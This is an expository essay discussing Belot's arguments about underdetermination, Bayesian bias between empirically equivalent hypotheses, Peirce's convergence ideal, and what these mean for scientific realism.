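Scientists prefer theories that are simple, general and good at explaining things, so they would reject the exception. Realists need this preference to be a guide to truth, and it isn't obvious why it should be. Quine regarded the preference as pragmatic, but held that revising our beliefs to make them simpler and more coherent is what following the evidence amounts to. That describes how people reason, but someone who doubts that the world is simple may still ask why such reasoning should lead to the truth.

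A realist could defend scientists' preferences among theories by pointing to their past successes. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they discovered Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they tried the same explanation and named the supposed planet Vulcan, but no such planet exists. Observation eventually showed which explanation was right and which was wrong, but it can't do this for two theories that share all their data. Past successes then help the realist only if scientists' preferences are as reliable when observation can't check them as when it can.

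Relatedly, Belot points out that data never change a Bayesian's odds between equivalent hypotheses, so a Bayesian who has a favourite in every group of them will keep all of these favourites whatever happens. For example, an astronomer who can measure only a planet's gravity may learn whether it is light or heavy, but her odds between solid and hollow, given its mass, will stay the same.

| Hypothesis | Before measuring | If the planet proves light | If the planet proves heavy |
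|---|---|---|---|
| Light and solid | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Light and hollow | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Heavy and solid | 0.50 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Heavy and hollow | 0.10 | 0 | 0.17 |

The astronomer accepts that the planet could be hollow, but knows in advance that no measurement will ever make "hollow" more probable than "solid". Belot thinks the astronomer favors a solid planet because of an initial bias, whereas a realist might say that the measurements support it. Belot agrees that nobody can learn anything without some initial bias, and objects only to a bias that no evidence could correct. The astronomer's final opinion depends on that initial bias and not on whether the planet is hollow.

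### Believing only what a method is guaranteed to find

Peirce wrote that scientists are convinced that investigation, if pushed far enough, will answer every question to which it applies. Belot takes the shape of space to be a counterexample. Gravimetry would be another if it were the only way to study the inside of a planet. These are cases of what Belot calls extra-strength underdetermination, in which no method is guaranteed to converge to the truth. Belot considers two ways to save part of Peirce's idea.

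The first is to say that science does not settle such questions. Scientists would believe the output of a method only if the method was guaranteed to converge to the truth. Belot objects that people should accept what they know follows from their beliefs, and this policy sometimes forbids that. In the earlier example, someone believes that a coin's bias is 0.52 but not that it is rational. Earman once suggested a similar policy for Bayesians. Belot replies that a researcher who followed it might be confident that a particular function relates two quantities, yet refuse to say whether that function is continuous.

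The hard raven problem is a simpler example. No method is guaranteed to find out whether all ravens are black. Taken literally, the policy therefore forbids an inquirer from believing that some ravens aren't black, even after seeing a white one.

A defender could adopt a narrower policy, suspending judgement only about what the whole data stream would leave open. An inquirer who saw a white raven could then conclude that not all ravens are black, while one who saw only black ravens could come to believe that every raven they will see is black, without taking a view on hidden ravens. This policy doesn't conflict with known consequences in the raven case, because the inquirer may believe anything that follows from their beliefs about the data stream. Belot's coin example doesn't count against it either, since no two hypotheses about the coin's bias give the same probabilities to the data.

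The narrower policy has a different drawback. If the background assumptions admit enough hidden possibilities, it requires people to be agnostic about many things they ordinarily think they know. It is also stricter than van Fraassen's view, which allows beliefs about a raven behind someone's back. And it distinguishes between questions in a way that, according to Belot, scientific practice does not.

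### Settling for agreement

The second way to save Peirce's idea is to require only that scientists eventually agree with each other, which they could do even if they failed to reach the truth. But Belot argues that agreement isn't guaranteed either, because some problems have no best method on which scientists could converge.

Suppose someone sees an endless sequence of ones and zeros and has to predict each entry before it appears. A method succeeds on a sequence if in the long run it is right at least two thirds of the time. One method always predicts that the next entry will be the same as the last. It succeeds on 1111… but is wrong at every step of 1010… after the first. A second method predicts 1010… for as long as the data fit that sequence exactly, and otherwise predicts as the first method does. It succeeds on 1010…. Any other sequence eventually departs from 1010…, and from then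 on the two methods make the same predictions. So the second method succeeds wherever the first does and on one more sequence.

The same trick improves any method. One can always construct a sequence on which the method fails, by making each entry the opposite of what the method predicts, and then add an exception for that sequence. So if scientists may use any good method, some of them will disagree forever on some sequences. To guarantee agreement, they would have to forbid methods that they know to be more successful than their own, and Belot sees no reason to value agreement that much.

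For the same reason, Belot objects to the idea that rationality permits only one set of initial biases, since this would also make some methods irrational even though they are known to be more reliable than the permitted ones. However, this objection comes from problems of prediction, and it has less force against a realist who wants a single rational preference only between theories with the same data. No method is more reliable than another in both of two equivalent worlds, so such a realist wouldn't have to forbid a better method, but would still have to explain why their preference is the rational one.

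### What Belot concludes about realism

Belot writes in the paper's abstract that scientific realism is hard to maintain if science doesn't tend towards the truth in Peirce's sense. In the more cautious last section, Belot says that the preceding discussion is not an argument against realism, and asks only that realists stop being complacent about underdetermination.

The caution is appropriate. The realism that Belot describes requires only that success gives some reason to believe a theory, even a weak or defeasible one. Gravimetry and the shape of space show that the first premise is true of some scientific questions, but nobody has shown that it is true of most theories. The second premise depends on whether a preference that no data could correct can count as a reason for belief. Realists who think it can must defend that preference without relying on future evidence.

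Belot ends with a passage in which Peirce expects readers to give up a belief once they see that it depends on anything other than the facts. Peirce wanted a method that would let the world alone determine our beliefs. Belot thinks that most of us admire this willingness to give up beliefs, though few would go quite as far as Peirce, and that there is no hope of achieving the method he wanted. Belot then asks what stable position remains for people who accept both points.
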